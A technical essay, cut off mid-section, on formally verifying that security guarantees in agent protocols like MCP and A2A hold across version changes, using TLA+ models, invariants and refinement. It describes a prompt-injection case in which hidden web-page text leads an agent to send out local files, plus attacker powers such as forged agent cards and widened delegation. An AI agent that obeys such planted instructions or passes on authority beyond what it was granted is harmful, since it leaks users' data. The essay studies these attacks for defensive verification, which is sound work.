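# Verifying that security guarantees survive version changes in agent communication protocols

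## What agent protocols are, how they change, and what a proof about one covers

An agent communication protocol is a published set of message formats and rules that AI agents use to call tools or delegate work to other agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI application, the client, to servers that offer tools and data. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent find another and hand it a task. Most developers use these protocols through a software development kit (SDK), a library that builds and reads the messages for them. MCP's main SDKs draw close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the July 2026 release announcement from the project that maintains the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

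Both specifications change often, and software written for old versions stays in use. A security guarantee, for instance that a tool never deletes a file without the user's approval, may hold under one version and fail under the next. It may also hold when communicating programs use the same version but fail when they use different ones. Formal verification means describing a protocol mathematically, then either proving that such a guarantee holds or finding a sequence of steps that breaks it.

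### One tool call and one delegated task

Suppose a user asks an application to look up otters, and an MCP server offers a search tool. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) compares the old and new forms of this call. In version 2025-11-25, the client starts a handshake by sending an `initialize` message with the protocol version it wants, its capabilities and its name. The server replies with a session identifier. The client sends `tools/call` only after receiving this reply. The call contains the tool name `search`, the argument "otters" and the session identifier, which the server uses to look up what it has stored about the session.

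In version 2026-07-28, a client can call a tool with a single request. The HTTP headers carry the version, the method and the tool name, and the client describes itself in a `_meta` field in the body. The server keeps no protocol-level record between requests, so any machine in a pool can answer. If a server needs to remember something, such as a shopping basket, it issues a basket number, which the language model passes back as an ordinary argument.

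The versions also differ in how a tool gets the user's confirmation partway through a call. A server on the older version sends the client a request over an open connection. A server on the newer version returns a result marked `input_required` with its questions, and the client repeats the original call with the answers attached. MCP calls versions up to 2025-11-25 *legacy*, versions from 2026-07-28 *modern*, and software that supports both *dual-era*.

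In A2A the unit of work is a task. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) uses a route-planning agent as an example. The client agent first fetches the remote agent's *agent card* from a fixed path on the remote agent's site. The card lists the remote agent's addresses, skills, login methods and supported protocol versions. The client then sends a message to one of those addresses, with the header `A2A-Version: 1.0`, an access token and the text "Route Mountain View to SFO, avoid tolls". The remote agent opens a task, which moves through states such as submitted, working and completed while the client polls or listens for updates. If the remote agent needs a credential or a human decision, it moves the task to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED`. Under the specification, this change of state does not by itself authorize anything. The remote agent may pass part of the job to a third agent and may call its own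 tools over MCP, so a single user request can involve several parties and both protocols.

### The versions so far

Most of MCP's security changes concern OAuth, a standard that lets users allow an application to act on their account without giving it their password. An *authorization server* verifies the user's identity and issues an access token, which the application presents to the server that hosts the tools.

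The MCP rows below follow the project's changelogs for the March, June and November 2025 versions (Model Context Protocol, 2025) and the July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*). The A2A rows follow Ghumare's migration guide and the Python SDK's release notes (A2A Project, *a2aproject/a2a-python v0.3.0*, 2025). The date of A2A 1.0, 12 March 2026, comes from a developer's write-up, *A2A v1.0.0 Is Live*.

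| Version | Security-relevant change | Other change to the messages |
|---|---|---|
| MCP 2024-11-05 | No authorization framework | First version |
| MCP 2025-03-26 | Authorization based on OAuth 2.1; labels for read-only and destructive tools | New HTTP transport; batches of requests allowed |
| MCP 2025-06-18 | Tool servers become OAuth resource servers; clients must support resource indicators | Version header after the handshake; batches removed |
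| MCP 2025-11-25 | Client ID metadata documents recommended; consent to extra permissions in stages | Experimental support for long-running tasks |
| MCP 2026-07-28 | Clients validate the issuer; stored client credentials tied to one issuer; Dynamic Client Registration deprecated | Handshake and sessions removed |
| A2A 0.3 (July 2025) | Signature field on agent cards; mutual TLS added to the login methods | Card moves to a new path |
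| A2A 1.0 (March 2026) | Exact rules for producing and checking card signatures | New wire types: `kind` tags gone, `working` becomes `TASK_STATE_WORKING` |

Parecki (2025), a contributor to the authorization text, explained that since the June 2025 change, tool servers no longer issue tokens or log users in, and a separate authorization server does both. A *resource indicator* is a field in the client's token request that names the server the token is for, so that a malicious server cannot obtain a token meant for another. A *client ID metadata document*, as Parecki (2025) described it in November, describes a client and is hosted at a web address the client controls. The older method, Dynamic Client Registration, requires each client to register with each authorization server.

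Issuer validation counters a *mix-up attack*, in which a client that uses several authorization servers loses track of which one answered and sends a login code to the wrong one. According to the release announcement, clients validate the issuer before they redeem a code, and the vulnerability is fixed. The changelog is weaker because it says only that authorization servers *should* include the issuer and that clients *must* check it when it is present. If a server omits the issuer, the client has nothing to check. Someone who modelled the announcement would therefore prove a stronger guarantee than someone who modelled the changelog.

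Sources disagree about when A2A introduced card signatures. *A2A v1.0.0 Is Live* lists signed agent identity among the things no 0.x version had, while Ghumare dates the signature field to 0.3 and only the exact signing procedure to 1.0. The procedure matters because a signature covers exact bytes, and the same card can be written with its fields in a different order or with different spacing. Version 1.0 fixes one canonical form to sign. A valid signature shows only that the card is intact, so the client has to decide separately whether it trusts the organization behind the key.

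### States, steps and invariants

In formal verification, a *model* is a precise, simplified description of a protocol as a *state machine*, which consists of variables, their starting values, and the steps that may change them. An *invariant* is a condition that must be true in every state the model can reach.

Two variables are enough to model a tool that deletes one of two files, A or B, once the user has approved the deletion. The variables are `approved` and `deleted`, and each holds "none", A or B. The model below is written in TLA+, a language for describing systems as state machines. A primed name stands for the variable's value after the step, `/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", and `#` means "is not equal to".

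```
Init         == approved = "none" /\ deleted = "none"
Approve(f)   == approved = "none" /\ approved' = f /\ deleted' = deleted
DeleteOld    == approved # "none" /\ deleted' = approved /\ approved' = approved
DeleteNew(f) == approved # "none" /\ deleted' = f /\ approved' = approved
Inv          == deleted = "none" \/ deleted = approved
```

In the old version, the server stores its question and deletes the file it asked about (`DeleteOld`). Nine combinations of values are possible, but only five are reachable, and `Inv` holds in all five. In the new version, the server keeps no record and takes the file name from the client's repeated call (`DeleteNew`). If that call always arrives unaltered, `f` is the approved name and the same five states are reachable. If an attacker can alter the call, seven states are reachable, and in one of them the user has approved A and the server has deleted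 B. The path to that state, `Approve(A)` followed by `DeleteNew(B)`, is a *counterexample*.

This example simplifies and exaggerates what MCP did in July 2026. Remote MCP traffic normally travels over encrypted connections, and MCP's new version has a field, `requestState`, in which a server can encode an identifier to match a repeated call to the question it asked. But real regressions can look like this one, where the invariant hasn't changed and each line of the new version looks reasonable by itself.

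*Model checking* is the automatic search of a model's reachable states for one that breaks a property. TLC, the model checker for TLA+, covers every reachable state of a finite instance. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026), one of the first formal studies of agent protocols, used small instances with two or three agents and two capabilities. A counterexample at that size is a real behaviour of the model, but finding none proves nothing about larger systems without a separate argument that the result does not depend on size.

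*Symbolic provers* such as ProVerif and Tamarin treat cryptography as ideal, so that nobody can read or forge a protected message without the key, and they can prove properties for an unlimited number of sessions. They are best suited to secrecy and authentication. Zheng and Zhang chose TLC because they wanted counterexamples to replay as tests against running software, and because they cared about properties such as consent and audit records. Checking a version change probably needs both kinds of tool. MCP's new issuer check suits a symbolic prover, whereas the loss of the session mostly concerns state.

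### What an attacker on agents can do

Both kinds of tool need an explicit model of the attacker. The standard one, the *Dolev-Yao attacker*, goes back to a 1983 paper by Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao. This attacker controls the network and can read, block, change and replay messages, but cannot break cryptography.

Many attacks on agents don't require tampering with traffic. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a failure reported by the security group Snyk Labs as its running example. An agent fetches a web page through one MCP server, and hidden text on the page enters the language model's context as an instruction. The agent then reads a local file through a second server and sends the contents out through the first. Every message is well formed, and every tool does what it was built to do. An attacker who can only tamper with traffic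 would not find this path.

AgentRFC therefore adds three powers to the Dolev-Yao attacker, and the later study uses much the same set. The attacker can plant instructions in a tool's output, which the language model may follow. It can inflate capability claims, by forging a tool description or an agent card to gain access beyond what anyone authorized. And it can widen delegation, so that an agent passes on more authority than it received. The invariant against widened delegation is short: for any two different agents *A* and *B*,

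delegation[*A*][*B*] ⊆ original_caps[*A*],

so whatever *A* hands to *B* must lie within what *A* originally had.

The models separate the attacker's steps from the protocol's own steps and from accidents such as an expired credential, so a reader of a counterexample can see whether the failure required an attacker.

These models contain no probabilities. Obeying a planted instruction is a step that *may* happen whenever its conditions are met, although a real language model obeys some injections and ignores others. This makes a proof strong, since the guarantee holds even if the language model obeys every injected instruction the attacker can produce. A counterexample is weaker evidence because it doesn't show how often the attack would work.

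Zheng and Zhang checked five protocols against eleven principles and counted 33 violations. When they joined protocols through a bridge, 20 of 21 invariants failed. These high counts reflect the principles chosen as well as the protocols, because some principles, such as an audit record for every operation, go beyond what the specifications require. Zheng and Zhang label such cases separately and count only a breach of a "must" as non-conformance.

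### One text, one attacker, one set of assumptions

A proof about a protocol is a proof about a model, which represents a particular text, a particular attacker and a list of assumptions. In the toy example, the new deletion rule is safe if the attacker cannot alter the repeated call and unsafe otherwise. Zheng and colleagues assume the transport is secure, which is sensible for their purpose, but their results do not cover deployments where it isn't. Other assumptions are the size of the instance, ideal cryptography, and the modeller's reading of ambiguous sentences. The proof also does not show that running software follows the text, a claim that needs support from tests of the software.

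It is easy to lose track of which specification text a model describes. AgentRFC's bibliography gives MCP's version as 2024-11-05, but the study checks MCP's authorization rules, which first appeared in version 2025-03-26. Official material can also mislead. The sample request in the July 2026 announcement omits the protocol version and the client's capabilities, two `_meta` entries that every request includes according to the changelog.

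When the text changes, an old proof can go quiet without anyone noticing. One AgentRFC invariant ties credentials to sessions:

session_state[*s*] = "CLOSED" ⇒ credentials[*s*] = "REVOKED".

Modern MCP has no protocol-level sessions. A faithful model of it therefore has no session *s* for the formula to apply to, and a checker would report no violation only because it had nothing to check. Zheng and Zhang acknowledge this limit and call their results "versioned evidence".

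MCP names each version after the last date on which the maintainers made a backwards-incompatible change, according to the Model Context Protocol's versioning page, so compatible changes do not alter the name. A revision marked Current, as 2026-07-28 now is, may still receive compatible changes until a later revision supersedes it and it becomes Final, after which its text is fixed. "Verified against 2026-07-28" therefore does not yet identify one text. Compatible changes can also affect security, because they only have to keep old software working, and a new optional field can do that while giving an attacker another value to set. It is safer to record both the date and the exact commit in the specification's public repository.

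A protocol can also change when its specification adopts a new version of an outside document. The draft changelog for the next version of the Model Context Protocol lists, as a minor change, a move from draft 00 to draft 03 of the client ID metadata standard. Clients and servers that support the mechanism must then follow draft 03, so a model of client registration would have to follow it too.

### Why old behaviour stays alive

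Until 2026 the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had no fixed rule for retiring features. Its maintainers added request batching in one version and removed it in the next, less than three months later going by the version dates. MCP's deprecation policy now puts each feature in one of three states, Active, Deprecated or Removed. A feature must spend at least twelve months as Deprecated before removal, and the twelve months start with the release of the revision that first marks it Deprecated. The maintainers can shorten this to ninety days for an active security risk, meaning a published advisory or known exploitation with no way to mitigate the problem in place.

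Deprecated features must stay in the protocol for at least twelve months, and in practice the wait will be longer, because the policy allows removal only in a revision released after that period ends. Model Context Protocol's release plan of November 2026 schedules new versions for the last Tuesday of March and September, with the next on 30 March 2027. Features deprecated on 28 July 2026 reach twelve months in July 2027, so the first scheduled version that could drop them is that of 28 September 2027. The maintainers may still choose to keep them. The registry of deprecated features at Model Context Protocol (2026) lists no removals so far.

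The July 2026 version deleted the handshake and the session outright, as a breaking change, instead of treating them this way. The API company Zuplo draws the same distinction in its glossary. The policy therefore does not guarantee that the next version will contain everything in the current one. Old code can also remain after a feature is removed from the specification, since an SDK may keep the feature for as long as it supports a version that had it. When the maintainers adopted the policy, they had not yet settled how long the main SDKs must support an old version, and they had heard large implementers call indefinite support "corrosive tech debt".

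A2A versions also overlap. The SDKs offer a 0.3 compatibility mode alongside 1.0, and the JavaScript SDK reached general availability for 1.0 only on 22 July 2026, four months after the specification froze. Ghumare advises planning around that gap because the six language SDKs are released at different times. Python SDK 0.3.0 moved the agent card to a new path but could still serve it at the old one, so one agent may publish its card at two addresses.

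### Three questions about a new version

The notation *M* ⊨ Inv means that every reachable state of model *M* satisfies the invariant Inv. A version change raises three questions, and answering yes to the first or second does not settle either of the other two.

**Is the new version safe alone?** Every party uses only the new version, and the task is to show *M*<sub>new</sub> ⊨ Inv. For MCP, this means checking whether anything in the new version still ensures a guarantee that used to depend on the session.

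A program that supports both versions of a protocol needs its own model, *M*<sub>dual</sub>, which has to contain both sets of rules, the code that chooses between them, and any memory they share. GitHub (2026) describes such a program. Its MCP server prompts users to log in, and a wrapper in the Go SDK makes both the old and new prompting mechanisms work. In a program like this, an approval given through the old mechanism could satisfy a check meant for the new one, a mistake that neither version's specification would contain.

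**Is a mixed population safe?** In a mixed population, different parties support different versions, and each program may support only one. An MCP client written for 2025-03-26 isn't required to say which server a token is for, while a newer server may rely on every client doing so. The guarantee has to hold in *M*<sub>c</sub> for every assignment *c* of versions to parties, and the number of assignments grows quickly. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts that release as MCP's fifth. A program can support any non-empty subset of the five versions, which gives 31 possibilities, so there are 961 assignments for a client and a server and 29,791 for a chain of three parties.

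A complete answer about mixed populations would also answer the other two questions, since a fleet made up entirely of new software, or entirely of dual-era software, is one of the assignments. The questions are still worth asking separately because a model of one version is much smaller, and a counterexample in it is much easier to read.

Formal work on agent protocols has so far addressed the first question for one snapshot of each protocol at a time. It has also examined bridges between different protocols, such as MCP and A2A. AgentRFC and the larger study by Zheng and colleagues do both. The larger study appeared in June 2026, a month before the final text that removed MCP's handshake. No published study appears to verify two versions of MCP, or two of A2A, as a pair. The closest precedents come from older protocols, above all TLS, which encrypts web connections and whose designers had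 to deal with old and new versions running side by side.

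## Stating a guarantee so that two versions can be compared

Checking two versions of a protocol together requires a guarantee that makes sense in both. People tend to write guarantees using the terms of the version they are working with, as AgentRFC did when it tied credentials to sessions.

The way around this is to write the guarantee about events a user would care about, and to give each version a dictionary from its own messages to those events. Four events cover most cases:

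```
Ask(p, op, x)      the server asks whether p wants operation op on object x
Approve(p, op, x)  p's client answers yes
Effect(p, op, x)   the server carries out op on x for p
End(p)             p stops work and no longer wants anyone to act for them
```

Here p is a *principal*, the identity that the server has authenticated. The guarantee stays the same for both versions, but the dictionary changes. For MCP 2025-11-25, it maps `Ask` to a request that the server sends over an open connection, and for 2026-07-28, to a result marked `input_required`.

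The dictionary is also an assumption, and mistakes in it are easy to miss. If someone maps `Effect` to the server's success message instead of to the deletion, and the server deletes a file but crashes before replying, the model will not include the deletion.

### Agreement, secrecy, delegation and consent

In 1997, Gavin Lowe sorted the meanings of "authentication" into a hierarchy. Suppose party A finishes a run of a protocol, apparently with party B. Each level below includes the ones before it.

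- *Aliveness*: B has run the protocol at some point, perhaps with somebody else.
- *Weak agreement*: B has run it, apparently with A.
- *Non-injective agreement* on some data: B also played the expected role, and both parties hold the same values for the data.
- *Injective agreement*: each run that A finishes also matches a different run of B's, so an attacker cannot make A finish twice by replaying one run.

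The gap between the last two levels matters for confirmations in MCP. Let A be a server that has carried out a confirmed deletion and B the client, with the user's identity, the operation and the file as the data. An old server waited for the answer on an open connection, and the answer settled the one outstanding question, so each approval normally counted once. A modern server may get its own context back from the client in the `requestState` field. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) recommends that servers put the principal, a short expiry time and an identifier for the original request in that field, protect it against tampering, and check each item on return. These checks give roughly non-injective agreement with a time limit, but a client can still use the same approval twice before it expires. According to the page, a server that needs single use must enforce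 it itself. The guarantee "the server acts only on an approval" would hold in both versions, so a comparison based on it would miss this difference.

Neither version guarantees agreement with the user, because the client reports what the user chose, and a compromised client can report an approval that never happened.

Secrecy in its simplest form is an invariant: the attacker never knows a given value. Across versions, the hard part is deciding which values to protect. An old MCP server could store a user's shopping basket under the session identifier, which travelled in a header. A modern server issues a basket number instead, called a *handle*. Alexander (2026), in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, the proposal that removed sessions, expects handles to turn up in chat logs, copy-paste buffers and prompts to other agents. "The attacker never learns the identifier" would therefore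 fail in ordinary use of the new version. For servers with logins, a better guarantee is that knowing a handle *h* isn't enough to use it:

Effect(*p*, *op*, *h*) ⇒ *p* ∈ allowed[*h*].

The formula uses the set `allowed` rather than just the owner because the proposal lists sharing a basket with a colleague as a benefit of handles. Checking this formula would also have exposed a problem in the old version. Alexander notes that the Python SDK's session manager routed requests by session identifier alone, so any other logged-in user who learned the identifier could hijack the session. A server without logins can check only the handle, so the guarantee there still depends on the handle staying secret, and the proposal advises giving it at least 128 bits of randomness and a limited lifetime.

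AgentRFC's delegation invariant, delegation[*A*][*B*] ⊆ original_caps[*A*], compares sets of capabilities, so both versions must name capabilities the same way. If one version has a `files` permission and the next splits it into `files:read` and `files:write`, the subset test isn't meaningful until the dictionary translates all three permissions into lists of operations.

The formula also has a gap. Suppose Ana lets agent A read her calendar for one task, and A passes that permission to B. B already has its own permission to send email, and while working for Ana it passes that to C. The formula holds, since email was among B's original capabilities, but Ana never agreed to any email. A stricter version follows one task *t* along the chain:

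authority[*t*][*C*] ⊆ authority[*t*][*B*] ⊆ authority[*t*][*A*] ⊆ granted[*t*].

This may be too strict for a booking agent that is supposed to use its own accounts, so the modeller has to decide which guarantee the users need. The granted set can also grow legitimately. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a client that lacks a permission can start a *step-up* flow, requesting a new token that covers its earlier permissions plus the missing ones. If the invariant forbade any growth in a client's permissions, every step-up would be reported as an attack.

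Consent before sensitive actions takes the form

Effect(*p*, *op*, *x*) ∧ sensitive(*op*) ⇒ an earlier Approve(*p*, *op*, *x*).

Someone has to decide which operations the formula treats as sensitive. MCP servers can label their own tools as destructive, but Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires clients to treat such labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. If the formula relied on these labels, a malicious server could evade the check by labelling its delete tool harmless.

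These guarantees all concern what happens once two parties are talking. Downgrade resilience means that an attacker can't make them use a worse version than the best one both support. Stating it requires further events for the choice of version.

### A session formula that passes for an empty reason

Revocation is the guarantee most affected by MCP's July 2026 changes. AgentRFC states it as "if a session is closed, its credentials are revoked", and a small model of the old version can test it. In the TLA+ below, `EXCEPT` changes one entry of a table, `\A` means "for all" and `=>` means "implies".

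```
Open(s)  == /\ sess[s] = "NONE"
            /\ sess' = [sess EXCEPT ![s] = "OPEN"]
            /\ cred' = [cred EXCEPT ![s] = "VALID"]
Close(s) == /\ sess[s] = "OPEN"
            /\ sess' = [sess EXCEPT ![s] = "CLOSED"]
            /\ cred' = cred
Inv      == \A s \in Sessions : sess[s] = "CLOSED" => cred[s] = "REVOKED"
```

The `Close` step follows Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2025), which lets a server end a session at any time and requires it to answer 404 to later requests that carry that session's identifier. Those session rules don't mention access tokens, so the step leaves `cred` unchanged. TLC finds a violation of the invariant in two steps, where `Open(s1)` followed by `Close(s1)` leaves a closed session with a valid credential. Zheng and colleagues found the same trace in their larger MCP model, and it involves no attacker. If `Close` is changed to also revoke the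 credential, the invariant holds.

In a model of 2026-07-28, the set `Sessions` is empty, so the invariant is *vacuously true*. A token that could outlive its session in the earlier version can still outlive the user's work, but anyone who runs both models will see the invariant fail in the first and pass in the second, and may well record the July release as a fix.

To detect this, ask the checker the opposite question:

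```
NeverClosed == \A s \in Sessions : sess[s] # "CLOSED"
```

Here a violation is the desired result, because it supplies a *witness*, a behaviour in which some session closes and `Inv` can be tested. For the old model TLC returns `Open(s1)`, `Close(s1)`. For the new one it finds no violation, so `Inv` was never tested on a closed session. Every guarantee of the form "if P, then Q" should get one such extra run. Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM reported in 1997 that typically a fifth of the formulas in their first runs on a new hardware design passed trivially, and that each such pass pointed to a real problem.

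Dual-era software needs a witness for each version because only its legacy traffic has sessions. A single search finds a witness in that traffic even though the invariant covers none of the modern requests. The old formula is still needed for legacy traffic. According to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, a guide for TypeScript SDK developers, a client or server built by hand with version 2 of the SDK keeps using the 2025-era protocol unless the developer opts into the new one.

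Even where the old protocol applies, the condition can have nothing to apply to in running software. LangChain's *Terminate Session* documents an endpoint for closing an MCP session, but the server keeps no state, so the request does nothing. A client could call it and wrongly record that the server had closed a session.

Sessions were a poor match for the guarantee. Alexander reports that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop clients opened one at launch and kept it until the program closed. A server that revoked credentials at the end of each session would have logged ChatGPT users out after every call, and might have left a desktop user's credentials valid for days.

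### The same guarantee over tokens and client-carried state

Users want the session formula to guarantee that after `End(p)`, nobody can keep using the authority p gave. Restating that guarantee requires knowing what used to depend on the session. Alexander lists five things, and the July 2026 version moved each of them. Version data, the state of pending questions and basket numbers now travel in the client's requests, and subscriptions have their own stream. Tool lists may no longer change as a side effect of earlier calls, so a server that used to reveal its `query` tool only after a successful `connect_database` must now list `query` from the start and check a connection handle on each call. The guarantee "no queries before connecting" therefore has to be about `Effect`, not about which tools are visible.

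For credentials, the restated invariant covers each use of a token. If a server carries out an operation under token *t* at time *τ*, then

*τ* < expiry[*t*] ∧ audience[*t*] = this server ∧ *op* ∈ scope[*t*].

MCP's authorization rules are well suited to stating guarantees that can be compared across versions. Clients must send the access token with every HTTP request. Servers must check that the token was issued for them and return a 401 error if it has expired.

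`End(p)` doesn't appear in that formula because the authorization rules don't require anyone to revoke a token when the user's work ends. OAuth has a separate standard for revocation, RFC 7009, but MCP's list of adopted standards omits it. The most one can prove from these rules is a deadline. If access tokens last for a time *L* and nobody obtains a new one after `End(p)`, then no `Effect` under p's authority happens more than *L* later. With one-hour tokens, someone who steals a token may have up to an hour to use it. The condition about new tokens matters because many clients also hold a *refresh token*, which they can use to get new access tokens without asking the user. The value of *L* has to come from the deployment, because Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived tokens without specifying a lifetime.

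The new formula can also hold vacuously. Authorization is optional in MCP, and a local server that communicates over standard input and output should instead take its credentials from its environment. A model of such a server has no tokens, so the formula needs its own witness, and local servers need a separate guarantee.

The other half of the restatement covers state that the client now carries. If a server accepts a `requestState` value *b* from principal *p* on request *r*, then it must have issued *b* to *p* for *r*, and *b* must not have expired. The specification requires a server to protect the value's integrity if it affects authorization, access to resources or business logic, but only recommends binding it to the principal, the request and an expiry time. Integrity alone proves only that the server issued *b* at some point, not to whom or for which request. Bob could then present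 Alice's value, or a client could attach the state from a question about file A to a call that deletes file B, as in the counterexample from the two-variable model.

Official sample code shows how easily this goes wrong. In the release-candidate announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), a server sends the prompt "Delete 3 files?" with a `requestState` encoded in base64, which anyone can decode. The decoded value is `{"step":1,"files":["a","b","c"]}`, and it has no signature. If a server copied the sample and deleted whichever files the client sent back in the list, the client could swap in others. The specification page on the mechanism avoids the problem by showing a placeholder labelled "AEAD-protected blob" (AEAD is encryption that also detects tampering).

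Revoking this kind of state is harder on a modern server. An old server could cancel a pending question by deleting its record, but a modern one may have no record to delete. The value then stays usable until it expires, unless the server keeps a list of cancelled values. Early cancellation, like single use, therefore needs the server-side memory that the new design is meant to avoid. On servers with authorization, the token check gives some protection, because a repeated call is checked like any other request and fails once the token is no longer valid.

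Few servers have much to migrate. Alexander surveyed 1,000 open-source MCP servers, using a language model to classify them, and found that 90% made no reference to the session identifier in their own code. About 2.5% stored application data under it, and 0.5% tied login data to it. The servers in that last group relied on the session for security, and the proposal recommends reviewing their migration.

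### Refinement

Once the guarantee is stated in neutral terms, a verifier could check each version from scratch. A shortcut is to show that the new version does nothing the old one couldn't. The new model *refines* the old one if every behaviour of the new model is also a behaviour of the old, comparing only shared events and ignoring steps that change nothing visible.

Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport set out the standard proof method in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (1991). A *refinement mapping* turns each state of the new model into a state of the old one. It must leave the visible variables unchanged, map starting states to starting states, and turn each step of the new model into either a step of the old model or no change. If the old model requires something to happen eventually, the mapping must preserve that too. They proved that, under some technical conditions, such a mapping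 exists whenever refinement holds, provided that the prover may add variables that record the past or predict the future.

File deletion needs a variable of the first kind. The old server stores which file it asked about in a variable `asked`. The modern server doesn't store this and instead puts the file name into a signed `requestState`. The prover therefore adds a variable `issued`, which records what the modern server signed and doesn't affect any step, and maps it to `asked`.

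| Step in the new model | issued | approved | deleted | Same step in the old model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | none | none | Start |
| Server returns its question about A with signed state | A | none | none | Server stores its question about A |
| User approves | A | A | none | User approves |
| Client repeats the call with the state attached | A | A | none | Nothing changes |
| Server verifies the state and deletes A | A | A | A | Server deletes the file it asked about |

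In the old model the server never deletes a file other than the approved one. A new behaviour that broke this rule would map to an old behaviour that broke it, and there are none. The argument works for every *safety property*, meaning one whose violation shows up after finitely many steps:

behaviours(new) ⊆ behaviours(old) ⊆ behaviours that satisfy the property.

Without the signature, an attacker can change A to B in the returned state, and the server then deletes B. In the old model's variables, `asked` is A while `deleted` becomes B, and no step in the old model does that. The proof fails at this line of the trace, which shows the verifier that the proof depended on the integrity rule. A replay can't be detected from these variables, because deleting A twice leaves the same state as deleting it once. To detect a replayed refund, the model would need a counter.

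Agreement, delegation, consent and the token deadline are all safety properties and carry over to a refining version. "The server eventually revokes the token" is not a safety property, because no finite run can violate it. This is one reason to prefer the deadline.

Witnesses don't necessarily carry over to the new version either. Refinement can remove behaviours but not add them, so the new version may lack the runs that served as witnesses for the old one. For example, a server that refuses every request refines almost any other server. Even after a successful refinement proof, the verifier still has to rerun the vacuity checks on the new model.

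### Secrecy that depends on comparing runs

Taking behaviours away can also break a guarantee. "The attacker never learns the token" is a safety property and survives. A stronger kind of secrecy requires that the attacker's observations look the same whatever the secret is, and no single run can show whether that holds. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider gave such guarantees the name *hyperproperties*: a hyperproperty judges the whole set of a system's runs, where a safety property judges each run separately. Consider a secret bit and a public output:

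```
Old == out' \in {0, 1}
New == out' = secret
```

Under `Old`, both outputs are possible with either secret, so an observer who sees a 1 can't rule out either secret. Every run of `New` is also a run of `Old`, so `New` refines `Old`, yet `New` publishes the secret. This is the *refinement paradox*. It arises because `\in` can mean either that the protocol picks at random or that the specification leaves the choice to the programmer. A programmer who takes the second reading may let the choice depend on the secret.

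MCP handles could leak information in a similar way. Suppose Bob finds an old basket number in a chat log and calls a tool with it. Model Context Protocol advises servers to report in the error that a handle has expired or is unknown, so that the language model can recover. If a server looks up the handle before checking who may use it, Bob gets "expired" in a run where Alice once had that basket and "unknown" in a run where nobody did. Each run looks fine on its own, but comparing them shows that Bob learned something about Alice. A server can avoid this by checking permission first and giving Bob the same answer in both cases.

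Some hyperproperties survive refinement because removing runs can't break them. One requires any two runs with the same public inputs to have the same public outputs. `Old` fails this requirement, so a verifier who checked it would never have certified `Old`. The requirement is too strict for protocols that need random choices, so for those the verifier has to repeat the comparison for the new version. TLC checks invariants one run at a time, so the model for such a comparison has to contain two copies of the system. ProVerif and Tamarin can compare two systems directly.

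### A broken MUST, an unmet SHOULD and an unstated requirement

Specifications show how binding a requirement is with keywords that Scott Bradner defined in RFC 2119 (1997). MUST marks an absolute requirement, while SHOULD allows a party to do otherwise if it has a good reason and has weighed the consequences. A program can therefore ignore a SHOULD and still conform, so a faithful model has to include the step where the program ignores it.

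Zheng and Zhang label each property by its basis in the specification. *Spec-mandated* properties rest on a MUST and *spec-recommended* ones on a SHOULD. Two other labels cover requirements that the specification never states. *Hardening* applies where it omits a specific protection, and *completeness* where it leaves a whole layer of the protocol underspecified. The label affects what to do about a failure. MCP requires servers to sanitize tool outputs, so Zheng and colleagues could report a breach of the standard when the five injection payloads they sent passed through the SDK unchanged. A2A has no rule limiting what an agent may delegate onward, so reporting a failure there is closer to requesting a feature.

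Each label should apply to one exact formula and one party. AgentRFC labels credential revocation in MCP as recommended, citing a line that servers "SHOULD enforce token expiration and rotation", but expiry is not the same as revocation. Under the 2026-07-28 version of MCP, the single label would split, because MCP servers must reject expired tokens, authorization servers should keep token lifetimes short, and the specification doesn't cover revocation at the end of work.

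The table below compares labels across the July 2026 change. The rows on identifiers follow Model Context Protocol's security guidance for version 2025-11-25 and the current guidance in its *Security Best Practices*.

| Requirement | 2025-11-25 | 2026-07-28 |
|---|---|---|
| Support for authorization | Optional | Optional |
| Holding an identifier does not count as logging in | MUST (session) | MUST (handle) |
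| Identifiers are hard to guess | MUST (session) | SHOULD (handle) |
| Servers question the user only while handling a client's request | SHOULD | MUST |
| Authorization servers name themselves in their responses | Unstated | SHOULD |
| Credentials end when the user's work ends | Unstated | Unstated |

When a SHOULD becomes a MUST, the new version refines the old one. Conforming programs lose some behaviours and gain none, so old safety proofs still apply. When a MUST becomes a SHOULD, conforming programs gain behaviours that the old proofs don't cover. The message format may stay the same, and tests of existing software will keep passing.

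Whether the row on guessing shows a weakening of this kind depends on which part of the old version is used. The old security guidance uses MUST, while the old transport rules state only that a session identifier SHOULD be cryptographically secure. A cautious modeller would have assumed the weaker label from the start and would find no change.

The row on questions is also less clear-cut. The release-candidate announcement describes the old rule as a recommendation, but the 2025-11-25 transport rules also let servers send unrelated requests over a separate listening stream. In the new version, the MUST is almost redundant because a server can send the user a question only within its reply to a client's request.

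According to the Model Context Protocol specification, a future revision is expected to change the requirement for issuer names again, from SHOULD to MUST. Until then, a client must accept a response without an issuer name unless the authorization server has advertised that it sends one, so a model of version 2026-07-28 has to include that case.

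## Turning each version of the specification into a model

The specification expresses its requirements as sentences labelled with words such as MUST and SHOULD, but a model checker works on states and steps. Someone has to convert the text of both versions into models, using the same method for each. Otherwise, some of the differences found in the comparison will come from the modellers' habits rather than the protocols.

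The most detailed published method for agent protocols is AgentThread, the successor to AgentRFC and the framework used in the June 2026 study by Zheng and colleagues. It links every step in the model to the specification text it is based on, which also makes it useful for comparing versions.

### From a sentence to a step

Modelling a version starts with collecting its documents, which often contradict each other. AgentThread ranks them, with the specification's normative text first, then the schema (the machine-readable definition of the messages), then SDK and reference code, then examples. If the ranking doesn't resolve a contradiction, the modeller records an ambiguity instead of choosing an interpretation.

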